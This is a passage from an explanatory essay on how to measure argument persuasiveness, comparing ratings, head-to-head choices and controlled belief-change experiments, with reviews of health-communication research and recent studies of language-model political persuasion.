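| Choices, each rater hears both systems | 83 raters, 22 decided pairs | 166 |

Letting each rater judge both systems halves the work, and it does so for scores as well as choices. (With only 22 decided pairs the formula is rough, and an exact test would need a few more.)

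Head-to-head choices require fewer pairs than scores when raters can see differences too small to change a score. In the original example, direct choices settled about half of the ties. If those choices reflect a real preference for A (48 wins to 27 losses per 100 pairs), the researcher needs about 130 pairs, compared with 173 using scores. If raters forced to choose between tied arguments are only guessing (45 wins to 30 losses), the researcher needs about 259.

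### Ten ratings of one speech

These sample sizes assume that every rating or pair is independent. Suppose a researcher collects 170 ratings of system A by having ten people score each of 17 speeches. If one speech contains an unusually good example, all ten of its ratings are likely to be high. The researcher therefore learns less about the system from these ten ratings than from single ratings of ten different speeches.

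The loss depends on r, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same speech. With k ratings per speech, the effective number of independent ratings is:

Total ratings / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.1, the 170 ratings are worth about 89 independent ones. To match 170 independent ratings, the researcher would need about 323, spread over 32 or 33 speeches. If all 170 people had rated the same speech, their ratings would be worth fewer than ten independent ones, and adding more raters could never raise that figure above ten.

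When raters agree closely, a few of them are enough to measure one speech, such as a political advert that a campaign plans to broadcast. If the aim is instead to measure a system that can write thousands of speeches, the money is better spent on new speeches, because extra ratings of the same speech add little.

In comparisons, too, a hundred people choosing between one speech by system A and one by system B can establish which speech they prefer, but not which system generally argues better. To measure agreement between raters, though, researchers need at least two people to judge the same item.

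## Does an argument judged persuasive change minds?

Raters can agree on which of two arguments is more persuasive and still be wrong about which one changes more minds. Health communication researchers studied this problem well before language models, because people running anti-smoking campaigns often have to choose between several adverts before they can find out which one works. They usually ask members of the target audience to rate or rank the adverts, then broadcast the favourite. These ratings measure a message's perceived effectiveness, while its actual effectiveness is its effect on people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

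### A correlation across people

*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 earlier results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. People who rated a message as more persuasive tended to hold attitudes closer to the one it argued for.

The 0.41 is an estimate of what the correlation would be without random error in the ratings and attitude questions, which weakens the observed correlation. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.8, for example, an observed correlation of 0.33 becomes 0.33/0.8, or 0.41.

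Dillard and colleagues concluded that ratings are useful for choosing messages, although they left open whether the ratings are biased and whether the ratings cause attitudes to change. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe replied that the correlation can't support this conclusion, because it compares people, and choosing a message for a campaign requires comparing messages.

The invented example below shows the difference. Eight people rated their support for free buses from 0 to 100, then read a message in favour of them. Four read message A and four read message B. They then rated the message from 1 to 5 and stated their support again. Each row describes two people who began with the same level of support.

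| Support before | Rating of A | Support after A | Rating of B | Support after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 30 |
| 40 | 3 | 40 | 2 | 50 |
| 60 | 4 | 70 | 3 | 70 |
| 80 | 5 | 80 | 4 | 90 |
| **Average: 50** | **3.5** | **52.5** | **2.5** | **60** |

Across the eight people, the correlation between rating and final support is 0.83, about twice the figure Dillard and colleagues found. Yet message A, which has the higher average rating, moved only one of its four readers, while message B moved all four, so a campaign that chose by rating would have picked the less effective message.

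In this example, ratings and final support are correlated because both depend on the reader's initial view. O'Keefe suspects that the same happens in real studies. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting may find an anti-smoking advert convincing, while a committed smoker may find it stupid. If six months later the first has quit and the second hasn't, the ratings appear to have predicted the advert's effect, even if it had none. Some evidence supports this explanation. In several studies, non-smokers rated anti-smoking messages as more effective than smokers did, and in another, people who had already had the HPV vaccine gave messages promoting it higher ratings than unvaccinated people did.

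The mistake is easy to make. O'Keefe later quoted a passage from one of his own articles as a clear example of it.

### How often do ratings pick the better message?

To test whether ratings can be used to choose between messages, researchers need the average rating and measured effect of at least two messages. Many studies cited in support of ratings lack these data. In one, every participant saw the same three adverts and booklet about HIV testing.

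In a 2018 review, O'Keefe gathered 151 pairs of messages from 35 studies that had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly different from chance. Averaged over the 35 studies, the correlation between the messages' order by rating and their order by effect was close to zero, at about −0.05.

If we treat the 151 pairs as independent, the margin of error on the 58% is about eight percentage points. Ratings could therefore be right anywhere from about half the time, which is no better than chance, to about two-thirds of the time.

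The figure may also be too low, because the experiments that measured actual effectiveness are themselves subject to error. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story, and found that on average it matters little which option they take. When two messages are almost equally effective, a small experiment will often rank them in the wrong order. With 50 readers per message and a true difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, it will rank them correctly only about 69% of the time.

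If ratings and experiments each pick the truly better message 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right in 49% of pairs and both wrong in 9%, so they will agree in 58%. O'Keefe's result is therefore compatible with moderately accurate ratings. It is also compatible with useless ones, so a researcher who relies on ratings needs evidence that they are useful.

### Replies from health researchers

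O'Keefe's review drew several replies in the same year. Cappella defended perceived effectiveness as a reliable, valid and efficient measure. Noar, Barker and Yzer stressed how much the studies differed in their questions and designs. Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, argued that the success of real campaigns supports using ratings to plan them. Success alone is weak evidence for using ratings, because the adverts a campaign rejected might have worked just as well.

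A randomised trial provides better evidence. *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 1,514 American adolescents watched either adverts against vaping or control videos, with three videos at each of three visits over three weeks. The adverts got higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit, and by the end the adolescents who had seen the adverts were less susceptible to vaping than those who had seen the control videos. The ratings identified the more effective set of videos, but a campaign needs to pick the best of several prevention adverts, which is harder than telling a prevention advert from a control video.

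The trial also suggests that the wording of the question matters. Ma and colleagues asked about "effects perceptions" (the message's potential to change behaviour) and "message perceptions" (its potential to make people pay attention and think). In their statistical model, effects perceptions accounted for the whole influence of the adverts on susceptibility, while message perceptions accounted for only a small part. If the same holds for arguments, answers to "Did this make you less sure of your view?" might predict belief change better than answers to whether a speech was good.

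Judging a message persuasive may help to persuade the person who judges it. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two surveys, of 202 and 204 people, about messages that try to persuade by frightening their audience. The data fitted this explanation better than the reverse, in which people call a message persuasive because it has already changed their minds. However, surveys taken at one point in time are weak evidence about causation. Even if the explanation is right, it concerns effects within one person, so O'Keefe's objection about comparing messages still applies.

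*Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, which introduces another set of rating questions, describes an "ongoing debate" about whether such ratings reveal actual effectiveness.

### How researchers measure belief change

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Ask people for their position on a motion, for example from 0 to 100.
2. Assign them at random to read the argument or to join a control group, which reads nothing or reads about something else.
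3. Ask everyone for their position again.
4. Subtract the control group's average change from the readers' average change.

If support for free buses rises from 50 to 58 among readers and from 50 to 53 in the control group, the argument's effect is five points, not eight. The other three points would have come anyway, perhaps because people thought about buses for longer or saw something in the news. Random assignment matters because volunteers who choose to read an argument for free buses may already be growing more supportive of them.

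With random assignment, researchers can estimate an argument's effect without asking people's opinions beforehand. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which 24.4% of a control group agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 43.5% of those who had read an article by GPT-3 arguing for it, an effect of about 19 percentage points. Asking beforehand makes the estimate more precise, but some people may then repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

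### Small differences and little room to move

One argument may move people clearly more than no argument, but two good arguments usually differ much less from each other. Suppose that individual changes in position have a standard deviation of 20 points and that one system's arguments move people two points further than another's. For an 80% chance of detecting this, the researcher needs:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 2² ≈ 1,570 people per system

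This is one reason researchers turn to ratings. A few hundred judgments can separate two systems, though possibly on a different quality.

Someone whose belief in a claim is already 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points, however good the argument is, so an audience of supporters will make every system look weak. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) avoids this problem by having a language model argue for a claim with people whose belief in it was below 40, and against it with people above 60. With people in between, the model argued a randomly chosen side.

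Without a suitable comparison group, regression to the mean can be mistaken for persuasion in this design. Some people give an unusually low first answer by accident, and their second answer will tend to be higher whatever they read in between. Because the model always pushes people with low answers upwards and people with high answers downwards, this change looks just like persuasion. A control group changes in the same way, so subtracting its change removes this effect.

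### Answers given to please

After reading an argument for free buses, a participant can guess what answer the researcher wants. Some people may report more support out of politeness. A control group doesn't fully correct for this, because people who read about something else don't get that hint. Comparing two persuasive systems is safer, as long as both make the desired answer equally obvious.

Researchers can also question participants again months later, when those who were only being polite have little reason to remember their original answer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this after five to ten months. Conversations with AI had initially moved people by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, of which 1.9 points remained. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish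 from zero. The researchers argue that lasting effects are hard to explain by politeness or inattention. That is reasonable for the part that lasted, but the part that disappeared could have been politeness or real persuasion that wore off.

A third approach is to test whether people will give up money. In another of their experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group.

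Measuring behaviour is often impractical, and researchers disagree about how well measures of attitudes can substitute for measures of behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated.

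### Why a debate vote is weaker evidence

Debates scored by opinion shift also poll the audience before and after, but they seldom have a control group. Its absence matters most when the audience starts out unevenly divided. Suppose 80 of 100 listeners support the motion and 20 oppose it, and a tenth of each group change their vote for reasons unrelated to the debate. Eight people move to Con and two move to Pro, so Con wins even though the debate persuaded nobody.

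A second audience that voted twice without hearing the debate would reveal this drift. Swapping sides cancels the drift only on average, so noise remains when the count is small, as it is for TreeDebater's lead in opinion shifts. Swapping sides also can't show whether either system changed any minds.

The vote is also hard to interpret because both sides speak. If ten listeners move to Pro, Pro may have argued well or Con may have argued badly. The vote can still decide the winner, but it doesn't measure how far either speech would move someone who heard it alone.

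### Belief change with recent models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) measured how much seven models changed people's beliefs in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first experiment, in August 2025, participants either chatted with a model, watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, or were in a control group. The models argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or against a higher minimum wage.

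The table shows how much each one raised the share of people on its side, in percentage points above the control group.

| Persuader | College fees | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Human video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The human figure for the minimum wage comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants. All the models were more persuasive than the one-minute video adverts, though a conversation also holds people's attention for longer.

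The differences between models are much smaller than the models' effects on opinion. On college fees, Claude's lead over Grok is 3.6 points, only about twice its standard error, even in an experiment with almost 13,000 people. Which of GPT-4.1 and Grok is more persuasive also depends on the issue.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, each model argued against the view the participant already held, so every participant had room to shift toward the model's position. The average effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The models ranked in the same order on both issues.

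Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with expert humans. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, had a text conversation with a persuader and rated it again, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. AI moved people about 13.9 points more than the control chat did. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could research the issues in advance. AI moved people 4.6 points more than these debaters did in the same experiment. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different human groups.

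### Does good debating change minds?

These experiments also raise doubts about whether some of the qualities that debate raters reward change minds. A speech needs "powerful evidence" to get the top score on TreeDebater's rubric, but the two teams' results conflict on whether evidence persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that groups of persuaders who made more checkable claims per conversation moved people further, whether or not the claims were accurate. Chen and colleagues told some models, chosen at random, to argue with information. This made no difference overall, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

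Rebuttal is another example. Debate judges expect it, but Chen and colleagues found that participants changed their views less in conversations where the model challenged or rebutted them more. The model may have argued back more with stubborn participants, so this doesn't prove that rebuttal backfires. A debate audience also differs from these participants because it watches someone else being rebutted.

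### Both measures on the same model's arguments

Only a few studies have measured both judged persuasiveness and belief change for the same model-written arguments. The largest is by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants rated their conversation partner after giving their final position. In one condition, the researchers made the AI write at a human debater's speed and length, which cut its average reply from 294 words to 55. Its effect on beliefs fell by 4.2 points, and participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments fell by 11.8 points out of 100.

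Here, the version that people judged more persuasive also changed more minds. This is the comparison O'Keefe asks for, because it is between two versions of the AI rather than two kinds of people. However, the versions were very different, so the result doesn't show that ratings could separate two similar systems. The AI had also just tried to persuade the raters, who may have called its arguments strong because they had changed their minds. A panel of outside raters wouldn't have that experience.

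The charity experiment gives some reason to suspect this. Participants rated the AI above the professional fundraisers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such uniform ratings may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced". In the policy conversations, participants also judged accuracy poorly. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

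In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), where people debated with a language model, different strategies ranked highest for opinion change and for perceived persuasiveness. Pointing people to real organisations or sources had the highest rate of opinion change, at 83%, while telling a personal story had the highest rate of perceived persuasiveness, at 50%. Logical appeals reached 50% for opinion change but only 34% for perceived persuasiveness. These figures come only from participants who changed their opinion, so they don't measure how often each strategy works on people in general.

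Noels and colleagues describe two more studies. Karinshak and colleagues found that GPT-3's pro-vaccination messages did better than official US government messages on both ratings and readers' attitudes. Matz and colleagues tested messages that ChatGPT had tailored to readers' personalities, and found smaller and less consistent effects on what people were willing to pay or donate than on ratings.

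No published study appears to have collected both scores and head-to-head choices for a set of model-written arguments and also measured, in a controlled test, how much the same arguments changed other people's beliefs. Without such a study, nobody can tell whether scores or head-to-head choices better predict which model will change more minds.

### Is persuasiveness one quantity?

Any such prediction would be harder if persuasiveness were several abilities rather than one. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published automated tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 language models, using computer programs in place of human listeners and raters. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

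Tests that scored the same kind of outcome, such as belief change or argument quality, agreed no better than tests that scored different kinds. The task seemed to matter more. The five tests of honest persuasion agreed moderately with one another (0.56), while the three tests of manipulation hardly agreed (0.03), partly because some models refused to manipulate. Simulated listeners may not respond as people do, but a model that ranks first for persuasiveness on one test could plausibly rank much lower on another, even if both tests are sound.
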